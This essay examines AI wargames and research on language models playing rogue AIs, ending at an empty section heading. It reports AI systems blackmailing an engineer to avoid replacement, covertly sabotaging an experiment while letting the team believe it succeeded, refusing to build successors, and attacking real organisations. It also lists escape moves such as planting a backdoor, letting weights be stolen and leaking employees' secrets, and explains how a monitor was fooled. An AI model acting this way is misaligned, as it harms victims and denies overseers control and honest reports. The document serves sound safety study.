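The AI player, Jan Kulveit, did not need a brilliant plan to gain influence, because the other players handed over control themselves. Mowshowitz came away thinking that companies and governments will delegate their decisions to AIs that merely appear helpful and aligned, because those that refuse will lose to those that don't. During the game he raised concerns about alignment with the President, but the player in that role was focused on geopolitics and did not respond.

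The gap between a human player and a superintelligence matters less for the part of the story in which people hand power to the AI. If people would hand power to any AI that seemed trustworthy, an ordinary person can play the AI well enough to show it. But players know that the session will last only a few hours and that nobody will suffer if they trust the wrong machine, so they may delegate more readily than a real chief executive would.

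### Adler's rival in Chinese hands

Adler's session lasted five hours. Other characters asked his AI for advice about superintelligence, and he told Goldman that this led to some awkward conversations. Then the facilitators surprised him by adding a player who represented a rogue AI in the hands of the Chinese government.

Adler was surprised that the biggest struggle might be between AIs rather than between humans and an AI. He concluded that people need to monitor the channels AI systems use to communicate with one another, since the systems might collude. He also suggested treating AIs the way companies treat insider threats, with controls that would prevent serious harm even if an insider had bad intentions.

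The organisers did much to create the rivalry. They introduced the second AI player, and their starting position puts a stolen copy of the American model in China. Two people playing separate AIs, each told to pursue its own goals, will probably compete. The two AIs might have cooperated from the start if one person had played both.

Two such AIs might not be rivals in reality. If China's AI began as a copy of the American one, the two could have almost the same values, and an AI that wants to survive might regard its copy as itself. In the *AI 2027* ending where the race continues, the American and Chinese AIs do cooperate. The two countries agree to build a joint system that combines their AIs' goals, without realising that both AIs are misaligned. Adler's warning about collusion therefore repeats an idea from the scenario his session was based on, while the contest between the AIs more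 clearly arose during play.

His advice applies whichever of these is more realistic, because monitoring messages between AI systems would help against AIs that conspire and would also reveal a conflict between them.

### The pause that worked and the pause that didn't

One participant has compared two variants of the exercise that they played, both involving a government unusually worried about AI. In the earlier game, this was the US government, which led an international pause, and the humans won easily. The game resembled Plan A, the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the organisers offer as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence by ten years, until 2040.

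The later game, "Optimal China", gave China the same concern and competence. Its government considered both the risk of human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players were to act as they expected the real companies and governments would. This time the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed the difference to what each government could offer. If talks failed, the United States could still expect to win the AI race, at some risk that the AI would take over. China would therefore accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China made a counterproposal in the American-led game, even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing Washington to support it. In "Optimal China", where China wanted the pause, it had little to offer the United States, which was stubborn and ahead in the race.

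This is a sensible account of bargaining power, but much of it describes the starting assumptions. The organisers gave the United States more computing power and, in one game, a government that wanted to use it to get a pause. Brazil doesn't appear among the roles in Adler's session, so its refusal may have been a facilitator's ruling rather than another player's decision. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly in "Optimal China" and pressed for a deal earlier, which suggests a different player might have done better.

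The assumed speed of AI progress hurt China too. The game began about nine months before superintelligence, which left few rounds for diplomacy. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median estimate of two years to get from AI that automates coding to superintelligence, and a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more. With even two years, China might have closed some of the gap in computing power or waited for an American election.

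The two games also had different AI players, or at least different draws of the AI's goals, and perhaps different people in most other seats. Even if it made no difference which country led, and each game had an even chance of ending well, the American-led game would end well and the Chinese-led one badly a quarter of the time. The comparison is useful for ideas about diplomacy, but it does not measure how much American leadership helps.

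### Persuasion and how the players handled it

In "Optimal China", the AI gained much of its power by persuading people. The participant thought that an AI could effectively take over the world this way early in the game, when it was very good at persuasion but not yet superhuman. Once AI reaches a certain level, everyone who matters needs an AI adviser to keep up. The advisers can then use any disagreement among humans to advance their own goals.

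Persuasion could also undermine the specification, or spec, that AI companies publish to describe how their models should behave. An AI with misaligned goals might still follow its spec and let people correct it. But if it influences the people who write the spec, they may rewrite the rules to match its values, and it could then act on those values without breaking any rules. The participant concluded that developers should perhaps be especially careful to prevent AIs from unduly influencing their users.

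The participant was not sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the exercise. That doubt matters because persuasion in a tabletop exercise can happen in several ways. The AI player may persuade another player, as Yudkowsky had to do in the AI-box experiment. A player may decide that the President would trust the adviser and act accordingly. Or the facilitator may rule that the AI is now so persuasive that people believe it. Only the first tests anyone's ability to resist an argument, and even then a human is making the AI's arguments.

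Participants also disagree strongly about how persuasive an AI could become. Mowshowitz argued at The Curve that an AI could be far more persuasive than the best humans because it could imitate them, read every signal, take unlimited time to think and rehearse the conversation on simulated people. Others at the conference thought humans were already close to the limit, and he noted that he had failed to convince them. A table of people who share his view will probably let the AI player achieve more through persuasion. After his own game, he observed that when superhuman persuasion appeared had a large effect on how events unfolded.

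### An AI with some scruples

The AI in "Optimal China" strongly wanted power, but ethical limits ruled out certain ways of getting it. The American companies tested it for misalignment and found none. Their tests mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would not have committed.

For example, a company might leave a password where the AI can find it, to see whether the AI will use it to steal money. An AI with these limits would leave the password alone. But if the company asked it the next day how to allocate computing power, it might recommend a plan that also puts more decisions in its own hands, and the password test would have given no warning of this.

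The AI's character came from the draw, and either the company players or the facilitator decided what the tests covered, so the AI was bound to pass. The example is useful because researchers can check its weak point outside the game, by asking whether real companies test for quiet power-seeking. As far as the participant knew, no really good tests for power-seeking or persuasion existed, because it is hard to construct realistic situations in which to observe them.

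This question would not have come up if the AI player had been told only to take over the world. The player might have tried something flagrant and been caught, which would have made the company's tests look better than they were. Mixed goals are harder to play, but they may be closer to what a developer would get from training that partly worked.

Another of the AI's goals was to follow its spec to some extent, so the players used OpenAI's Model Spec as a reference. The AI player used it much as a red cell uses written doctrine when playing a foreign army. The player gave first priority to principles such as human rights and second priority to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

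One consequence was that during a power struggle inside a US AI company, physical control of the computers became important, because whoever had it could write the system prompt. The AI player also had otherwise similar AIs with different system prompts come into conflict. The player decided on these conflicts, but they followed from a published document, so others can argue about whether the player applied it correctly. That is seldom possible when an AI's goals exist only on a role card.

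Less expectedly, the game's missile strikes on data centres made Taiwan more important. They destroyed much of the world's computing power, and Taiwan is the largest source of new chips. If the world's stock equals 24 months of Taiwanese production, one more month adds about 4%. If strikes destroy three-quarters of that stock, the same month's production adds about 17%. This arithmetic doesn't depend on anything else in the game.

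### Unplugged too late

Well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials played a game in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The AI went rogue conspicuously, and the players responded by agreeing on an international shutdown and unplugging the servers.

The shutdown took a few months of game time to complete, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost. They thought the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and rebuild its power, perhaps by hacking, by manipulating people or by a method none of them could imagine.

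The AI's victory was a shared opinion about what would happen after play stopped, not an event in the session. The players chose to shut the systems down, and the facilitator probably decided on the delay and the surviving copies. Vermeer's analysis for RAND also found that existing tools would be unlikely to work against an AI that had spread worldwide, but this AI had only a few machines left.

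It is unclear how much a superintelligence could do with so little hardware. Goldman describes *AI 2027* as a scenario in which AI systems could be using 1,000 times more computing power than GPT-4. An AI reduced to a few computers might run very slowly, or only as a much weaker version of itself. The players could reply that it would only need to earn money, rent more computers and stay unnoticed. Another session could start from their final position and have the AI player attempt this, with an umpire ruling on each step.

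One of the players later suggested that the shutdown may also have contributed to the defeat by removing every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. In Adler's session, by contrast, another powerful AI looked like an additional danger. Neither game tested whether trustworthy AIs could defeat a rogue one, which would require at least one AI to draw aligned goals and the humans to leave it switched on.

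### AIs that refused to build their successors

In *AI 2027*, the misaligned AIs design better AIs that share their goals. In at least one session, all the AIs were misaligned, but their players refused to do this. Like the human developers, they risked creating superintelligences they judged they would not be able to control.

Readers who heard about this game disagreed about how likely an AI would be to refuse to build a successor. One thought that an AI might build one anyway, because another company's AI would go ahead if it refused. Training also rewards AIs for being productive researchers, so they may come to believe whatever lets them keep working, including that their successors will be safe. Another replied that humans are racing to build AI largely because they are uncertain about the danger, and that this uncertainty should shrink as AIs learn to think more clearly. A third pointed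 out that the argument for refusing works only if controlling a successor is very hard. An AI slightly more intelligent than a human might find a solution that we had missed, and then it would have no reason to refuse.

The AI players' refusal was a surprise, since the AI in the organisers' own scenario did not refuse. It may still reflect human caution, because a player who has spent years worrying about people building uncontrollable AI can easily imagine an AI with the same worry.

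In another session, an American AI also refused to improve its company's models, this time because the Trump administration had taken control of the company and the AI wanted people it trusted in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress. In what seems to have been the same game or a very similar one, the AI wanted to follow its spec and help humanity flourish but did not believe that its leaders wanted this. A participant doubted that the session was realistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mixture of values that combined loyalty to the spec with a short-sighted tendency to seek rewards through loopholes.

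AI players have also missed some moves. A reader of *AI 2027* asked why its misaligned AI, when about to lose access to its shared memory, did not protect itself. It could have planted a hidden way out of the company's network, let a competitor steal its weights, or leaked embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to slow down. One of the organisers called this the best objection they had received so far. He said none of it had happened in the wargames, possibly because the players lacked imagination, though he also thought the first two moves might be too risky for the AI.

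The players could have had good reasons not to try these moves. But if over a dozen groups never considered them, the exercise has the same weakness as the Naval War College's games against Japan.

### Who plays and who writes about it

Participants have publicly described only about nine of the 30 or more sessions, some in just a sentence or two, and a few of these accounts may be of the same game. Players who met a surprising AI have more reason to write about it than those who spent four hours on an inconclusive negotiation. The organisers know what each AI player drew and how each session ended, so a table of both would show how often a misaligned draw led to a bad ending.

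Confidentiality makes the existing accounts harder to use. The participant who compared the two pauses was bound by the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what happened at a meeting but not who attended or who said what. So readers don't know whether the person who found the AI so persuasive was playing the AI, advising a government or representing one of the companies.

The players are also an unusual group. Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI, where Kokotajlo was his teammate and friend. Mowshowitz had heard that the one game with players from a national security background was rather hopeful in important ways, and wanted to know whether that would happen again. If it did, the gloomier endings might partly reflect the beliefs of players who already worry about AI. The organisers report a wide range of outcomes, with cyberattacks in every session, an invasion of Taiwan in some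 and a world war in a few.

An animal-advocacy group later adapted the exercise and met 19 of the movement's leaders in Warsaw in September 2025. The roles included governments, AI companies, farm businesses and the media, with no mention of an AI player. Both of the group's versions ended with the United States and China close to war, similar to some of the sessions with a rogue AI, so such a crisis can evidently occur without an AI player.

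### How many AIs should be at the table

Adler's session had two AI players, while in "Optimal China" one person represented AIs with several system prompts. A commenter who read about "Optimal China" objected that even several was too few. He expected the goals of future AIs to come mostly from their system prompts and the software around them, within limits set by the developer's spec. On that view, a single model could become thousands or millions of AIs, equally intelligent but with different aims.

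An organiser replied that the important factor is how much computing power each faction controls. In his account of the game, the AIs in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same system prompt and were designed to work together. They made up about 20% of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point. Thousands or millions of other AIs existed, but the five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. He therefore thought it reasonable to model one to four factions and treat the rest as minor AIs that could make trouble or issue warnings.

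The participant who wrote about the game added that the players tried to represent ordinary people's AIs. In one phase, the best model was not public, and one AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another, everyone had access to the best models. The public's AIs did not change the outcome much, though the participant thought they might have if there had been a pause.

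The organiser's argument is convincing about power but less so about goals. If AIs get their goals from system prompts, one company can give half the AIs in the world the same goals by giving them the same prompt. If they get their goals mainly from training, every copy of a model may have similar goals whoever operates it, and there could be even fewer factions than the organiser suggested. In both cases, a few large players are a fair starting point. But minor AIs could still matter without controlling much, for example if one noticed that a powerful AI was lying and told a journalist. They changed little in the game, but nobody had time to play them separately.

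Lifland gives another reason to concentrate on a few AIs. He told AXRP that in a fast takeoff, a small number of people or governments may become able to decide how the future goes. Many AIs might exist later, but their goals would follow from that early choice. He accepts that slower progress is plausible and would give more AIs time to become important. The right number of AI players therefore depends partly on the pace of progress, which the organisers set before the game starts.

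Larger events could give more AIs their own player. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* mentions The Endgame, a live role-playing wargame with about 40 players. The AI Futures Project has considered an online version of its exercise, which it hopes millions of people will eventually play. Language models would play the other characters, so no facilitator would be needed. A reader of Mowshowitz's account had already suggested having AIs play the AIs.

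## Language models cast as a rogue AI

Unlike a human player, a language model cast as a misaligned AI might actually be one, because its makers may not have given it quite the goals they intended. Its behaviour in the game could be a performance, as Adler's was, or a sample of what it would do outside the game.

### A wargame without people

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), language models play every part in a wargame. The game is set at OpenMind, a fictional company that has almost built artificial general intelligence. One model plays the company's AI and is told to gain trust and try to escape. Another plays a monitor that has to prevent the escape. A third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates and umpires the game.

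Each of the five turns covers a month. The AI and the monitor each send the narrator five actions. The narrator combines them into a single account of the month, then tells each side what happened from that side's point of view. At the end, the researchers ask the narrator whether the AI escaped, and its answer decides who won.

Thirteen models played both roles, with 50 games for every pairing, or more than 8,000 in all. Engels and colleagues left out a fourteenth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it often refused to play. They rated each model separately as the AI and as the monitor, using the formula used to rank chess players. They compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by a public site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. More able models were better monitors but hardly any better at escaping.

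This would be good news if it held outside the game, because progress in AI would help the guards more than the AI they were guarding. Engels and colleagues suggest that one reason for the result is that strong and weak models used much the same mix of strategies. The narrator may be another reason, since a cleverer plan helps the AI player only if Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies it as cleverer and writes the story accordingly. Hogan and Brennen found that a similar umpire in their Snow Globe system sometimes repeated itself from turn to turn or invented plans that the players had not made.

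Engels and colleagues told the narrator to be strict, which made little difference. But even a strict narrator cannot find out which plans would have worked. In two of their other games, the deceiving player's rating did rise with general ability. One was Mafia, a party game in which a secret killer tries to avoid the other players' votes. In the other, one model hid a fault in a computer program and a second model inspected it. Because the program had to run and pass its tests, the first model could not succeed just by telling a plausible story.

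Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. A model might invent a clever way to manipulate its operators but be unable to carry it out. They also note that the models behaved deceptively because they were asked to. They would have preferred to train models to act as adversaries, but many of the models were proprietary, so outsiders could not retrain them.

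### The scientist who kept coming back

In 12% of the transcripts, the AI tries to manipulate a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the narrator repeatedly introduced. Engels and colleagues found a character of the same name on a website where people chat with AI personas. That character is an underestimated security expert who longs for recognition.

If a human umpire invented the same scientist in one game out of eight, the players would soon point it out. A language model does this because it learned to write by predicting how existing text continues. When it continues a story about a secretive AI company, it supplies the sort of people and events that such stories usually contain. A language model may also have written the character on the website, in which case some of this material is already second-hand.

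No record exists of a superintelligence escaping from a laboratory, so a language model playing a rogue AI draws on the imaginary ones described in novels, films, safety papers and online arguments. The model can combine these sources in new ways, and the safety papers may lead it to better plans than the films would, but it is still working from human ideas about what an AI would want and do. Running more games does not solve this problem, because every game draws on the same writing.

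### A chatbot as an improvising actor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes everything a chatbot does as role-play. A company gives a model a description of a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as that character would. If the conversation starts to resemble a different kind of story, the character can change. The model may reply as a rejected lover to a user who talks like someone in a doomed romance. If a user threatens to switch it off, it may reply as a rogue AI protecting itself, because that scene is familiar from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

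On this account, the model differs from an actor who has studied a part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a game of 20 questions. An honest human player thinks of an object and keeps to it, but a model can give consistent answers without having chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers just as well.

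If an AI player is asked after a wargame what it was planning all along, it may describe a plan that fits its moves but did not exist when it made them. Organisers can reduce this problem by having the model write down a private plan at the start, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest for a guessing game.

They also ask what a chatbot would try to preserve if it played a character that wants to survive. Adler's character raised the same question. The model's answer would depend on its training text and the conversation so far, so two runs of the same wargame might produce AIs with different ideas of what counts as death.

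Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before companies train them to behave in particular ways, and they were unsure how far their account applies afterwards. Companies now do a great deal of such training, so "it is only playing a part" is a less complete explanation than it was in 2023. Shanahan and colleagues also caution against taking comfort in that explanation, because a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account can defraud someone of real money whatever character it is playing.

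### Blackmail when the model says the situation is real

When a model misbehaves in an invented situation, researchers want to know whether it would also tend to misbehave in real use. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* made the question prominent. In its best-known scenario, a model learns that a company is about to replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, and the lowest rate among five leading models was 79%.

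The scenario left the models little to do except act as villains, so no one had to instruct them to. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Mowshowitz quotes a tester, Wyatt Walls, whose own trial suggested that the concern for self-preservation depended on one line of the instructions, which can serve the same purpose as a role card.

Mowshowitz also reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it described its situation as a real deployment, but 6.5% of the time when it described it as a test. He took this as a bad sign for future safety tests, since a model that behaves well in situations that look like tests will seem safer than it is.

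That interpretation is plausible, but the researchers sorted the runs by what the model said rather than assigning its beliefs. A model that goes along with a story will tend both to accept the story's claim that it is deployed and to take the dramatic step the story invites. "This is real" could then be a line spoken in character, and the 55% would not show what the model does when it has good reason to think a real person will suffer.

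Anthropic's later work supports the idea that fiction was involved. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that Claude treated such tests as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AIs from its early training. They think it probably learned those expectations from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often under its own name.

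Training models on invented stories about AIs that behave well significantly reduced misconduct in the tests, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Combining such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. A model with a firm plan to protect itself would probably not have abandoned it after training on unrelated fiction.

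The original behaviour may still be harmful. A model that acts like a film villain whenever its situation resembles the start of a film has a disposition to act that way, even if it learned this from films. Such situations may also arise when the model is deployed, since companies replace software and employees have affairs.

### Suspicion of a test does not always help

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed newer models in a fictional AI company, where they helped run an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to report on itself. In the scenario, the AI assistant had objected, and the project leader had overruled it and restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of them it did so covertly and let the team believe the work had gone as planned.

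Seven of the 12 runs (58%) in which Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test involved covert sabotage, compared with four of the eight (50%) in which it did not. That difference means very little with so few runs, but there is no sign of the very large gap that Claude Opus 4 had shown. Lynch and colleagues also point out that a model may still suspect a test when it doesn't mention one.

The scenario did much to cast Gemini as a principled rebel, because it included messages in which Gemini had already protested twice and lost. Gemini could still have acted differently. Of eleven other models given the same scenario, only one sabotaged the experiment covertly, in one run. Several often intervened without permission but told the team what they had done. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models on these results, because they searched for situations that produced striking failures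 and adjusted this one mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

### When the simulation was real

In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, models attacked real organisations during what they had been told was a simulation. This reversed the usual problem, which is whether a model will treat a fictional situation as real. In July, Anthropic had attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September it considered that explanation too generous, and regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had said.

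The investigators looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded a malicious package. They showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence it had encountered, separately and without the surrounding context. These copies judged that 79% of the items probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

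The investigators paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers soon after it committed to the plan, but in close to none by the time it published the package. The evidence had not weakened, so the model seems to have grown more convinced that the situation was fictional as it became more involved.

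Anthropic also tested the effect of changing the evidence, which the blackmail comparison had not done. At one decision point, it added signs that the internet connection was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. It stopped following its original plan only when told explicitly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

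Mythos 5's belief that it was in a game does not fully explain what it did. If it had acted only because it thought nobody could get hurt, stronger evidence of real victims should have made it more cautious. The mistaken belief still played some part, because a plain enough correction changed its behaviour. The investigators found weak signs in the model's internal activity that it had doubts it did not express, but they regard this evidence as inconclusive.

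The other models varied. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access greatly reduced the attacks. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing its surroundings and wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the internet. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped every time if the investigators began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real.

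Anthropic then built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some respect. It was right, which makes the result hard to interpret, because many people also attack targets they know are imaginary when they play computer games.

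Models behaved better in the blackmail study when they believed they were being tested, but worse in these simulations. The type of test may explain the difference. A model that suspects an ethics test may conclude that it should behave well, whereas one in a hacking exercise may conclude that the organisers want it to hack. Telling an AI player "this is only a game" may therefore affect how it plays, and organisers can't know in advance whether it will behave better or worse.

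A model's belief that its targets are simulated can also mislead whoever is monitoring it. Anthropic gave one of its automated monitors the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. A human umpire who reads an AI player's private notes could make the same mistake.

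### Looking beneath the performance

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it plays a part. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Charles Darwin to test whether a model that asserts an outdated theory in character also comes to represent it internally as true. They used a truth probe, a simple statistical tool that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the pattern of activity inside the model. They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

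With instructions alone, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the assigned figure every time, but the way it represented the facts changed little. Training it on 300 answers written in character raised the score of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the trained model stood by those beliefs 14% of the time. The role still had some effect, since the model treated falsehoods that Darwin would have accepted as less false than ones he would have rejected.

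Sturgeon and colleagues compared these actors with models that showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the misaligned version of Llama, the probe score for false statements denying or excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended false statements 56% of the time when challenged, and usually reasoned from them in later answers. A more intensive kind of character training produced a rise of about 0.12, between those of the actors and the misaligned models, but the resulting models defended their false beliefs at least as often as the misaligned Llama. Models that defend false statements about equally often can therefore still differ considerably in their internal representations.

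The experiment suggests that a language model playing a rogue AI from a written brief is mostly acting, whereas training can produce something closer to a real change in belief. The evidence is indirect because no model in the experiment played a rogue AI, and the two kinds of model were tested on different sets of falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may detect how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than whether the model believes it. A model can also carry out its character's plans without believing its character's opinions, so a reassuring probe score would not help the defrauded customer in Shanahan and colleagues' example.

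In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied decisions rather than beliefs. They stopped 40 books and scripts partway through and had a language model play the main characters from there. At each important choice, they compared what the character did with what the same model did without the character's personality and goals, when it had only a name, a location and factual memories. The study covered six models and 3,846 such choices.

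In about three cases out of four, the model without a character already chose a course that the character would have accepted. The assigned personality changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. When the model's choice differed from the character's, the model's was usually more cautious. Most stories moved towards a standstill in which everyone kept their goals and waited, and only seven of 240 ended with a goal achieved. The models answered interview questions in character throughout, so they had not lost track of their roles.

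This caution could easily mislead someone watching a model play a misaligned AI. The model might make quiet moves simply because it rarely presses an advantage, and an observer could mistake them for the strategy of a patient AI that behaves well for years while waiting for a better chance. The same tendency may partly explain why ChatGPT stayed calm when playing Russia in the Arctic wargame, although the scoring there also discouraged escalation. Payne's simulated nuclear leaders show that models are not cautious in every game.

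A direct enough brief can still make a large difference. In 20 runs of a Snow Globe crisis between two invented countries, Hogan and Brennen got one armed conflict when both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, and 14 when both were told to pursue national aims even if that meant starting a war. Zhang and colleagues found that five of their six models usually followed a character description that clearly called for force, threats or deception. The models' own habits seem to matter most where the brief leaves room for judgement, and a model playing a rogue AI has to use judgement on almost every turn.

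### When the player is too well behaved

Engels and colleagues lost one of their 14 players when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to play a rogue AI. Their ratings therefore cover only models that agreed to the role, which probably differ from those that refuse. A refusal may show that a model would also avoid the behaviour in a real situation, or only that it avoids the subject.

A model that agrees to play a rogue AI may still play it badly. *Too Good to be Bad (2025)* tested how convincingly models portray characters at four moral levels, from paragons to pure villains, and found that the portrayals became less faithful at each step down. The models had the most trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters. They often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression.

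A misaligned AI is more dangerous if it is pleasant to work with and keeps its records in order, because open hostility toward its monitor would make it easy to catch. Safety training discourages the conduct this role requires, so a wargame in which a safety-trained model plays the AI could make monitoring look more effective than it would be against a real misaligned AI. This might even have contributed to the main result in Engels and colleagues' wargame, since a more able model can use its full ability as the monitor, a role its training encourages, but may not do so as the misaligned AI.

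Better safety training could make the problem worse. Kutasov and colleagues found that explaining why some actions are better than others improved Claude's behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples. That is useful in a product, but the training may also affect how the model plays a villain in a wargame, making the character milder. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in the earlier tests suggests that giving the character another name could weaken this effect, though the organiser would not know by how much.

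Wargame organizers could use a model that training has made misaligned instead of persuading a reluctant one to play the part. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic simulated part of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. This model's misconduct is more informative than a performance because its cause is known, but it represents only the sort of misalignment that comes from learning to cheat. Most people who run wargames also have no access to such a model, and a company would have good reason not to lend it to them.

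## Whether alien goals and superhuman ability can be played

A deliberately misaligned model, if an organiser could borrow one, would have real faults but would be no cleverer than systems that companies already run. People who play the AI are also limited by their own ability, and they have to act on goals they do not share. The table compares how the main exercises supply the AI's goals and its superior ability. The last column lists evidence that could show whether the portrayal was accurate, though in most cases nobody has published it.

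| Exercise | Who decides for the AI | Where its goals come from | How it gets superior ability | What could check the portrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box experiment | One person | The rules require it to seek release; the player invents the rest | The player may declare scientific feats but has to do the persuading | The transcript |
| The Treacherous Turn | Several people together | The scenario | Compute points and specialised knowledge | Recordings of complete sessions |
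| Intelligence Rising | Nobody; a facilitator rules on its safety | None until the safety roll | A technology tree | Several facilitators ruling on the same position |
| Robot Insurgency | RAND's scenario writers | The script gives no motive | The script has it spread worldwide | Technical study of how fast such agents could spread |
| AI Futures Project exercise | One or more people | A random draw | It grows each round at a forecast pace | Published model specifications and real safety tests |
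| Engels and colleagues' wargame | A language model | A written instruction to escape | The model's own ability, as another model judges it | Trying the plans on a real test system |
| Anthropic's blackmail tests | A language model | Its training and cues in the scenario | The model's own ability | The model's conduct in real use |

Green could compare results with real decisions, but no exercise in the table allows this because nobody has yet dealt with a superhuman AI that has its own goals. The available checks cover only parts of the portrayal, such as whether the players kept to the AI's goal.

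### Acting on a goal from a card

People pursue goals they don't share whenever they play a board game. If the only goal on the AI's role card is to make paperclips, the player can judge each option by whether it would lead to more paperclips. But the card doesn't determine most of the decisions that come up in play, such as whether to tell the company's safety team the truth.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro suggested a way to fill this gap in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and concluded that it would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It can't play while it is switched off, so it would resist anyone who tried to unplug it. More computing power would improve its chess, so it would try to break into other machines and take their resources. It would also protect its goal, because a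 robot that stopped caring about chess would stop playing.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a superintelligence could care about nothing except counting grains of sand. But he expects many intelligent agents to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, because these help with almost any final goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. Bostrom discusses five such aims: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also mentions information and keeping one's options open.

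Even an AI with a modest goal could seek unlimited resources. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make only 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there really are 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources.

If the argument is right, the goal on a role card may not matter much for most of a game. Suppose one player's AI has the goal of making paperclips and another's has the goal of calculating digits of pi. Both would try to stay switched on, gain computing power and seem trustworthy, and the other players might be unable to tell them apart. The difference would matter more in a negotiation, because a government could offer factories to one and computers to the other. It would also matter once either AI was powerful enough to do whatever it liked.

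Bostrom's version also helps with the question of whether an AI survives if a copy of it does. An AI that wants to survive only to make paperclips has little reason to mind deletion if an identical copy will carry on the work. Bostrom therefore thinks preserving its goals could matter more to such an AI than preserving any particular copy. This doesn't answer the question for Adler's character, which valued survival for its own sake.

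### How far the argument can guide a player

Bostrom says his argument predicts an AI's intermediate aims but "not the specific actions" it would take to achieve them. Much of a game consists of choosing those actions. A player may know that the AI wants more computing power, for example, but still have to decide whether to earn it, steal it or persuade someone to provide it.

The argument is also less definite when an AI has powerful rivals. Bostrom writes that strategic considerations then complicate these intermediate aims in ways people do not fully understand. For example, an AI might give up resources to win an ally, or change its goals so that others could trust its promises. Several sessions of the AI Futures Project exercise had more than one powerful AI, so their players had less theory to guide them.

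The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to examine what an AI would do if its basic desires were chosen at random. According to the summary of his findings in *The Veto Variable* (2026), such an AI would tend to protect its desires and to prefer options that leave it more choices later. But these are only tendencies, and Gallow would not give better than even odds that it would act to promote its own survival.

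A designer who makes every AI resist being shut down may therefore be assuming too much. But developers do not choose an AI's desires at random. They train models on human writing, in which nearly everyone wants to live, and then reward them for completing tasks, which a model cannot do once it is switched off. Either practice could make self-preservation more common than in Gallow's analysis.

### The temptation to play a coherent villain

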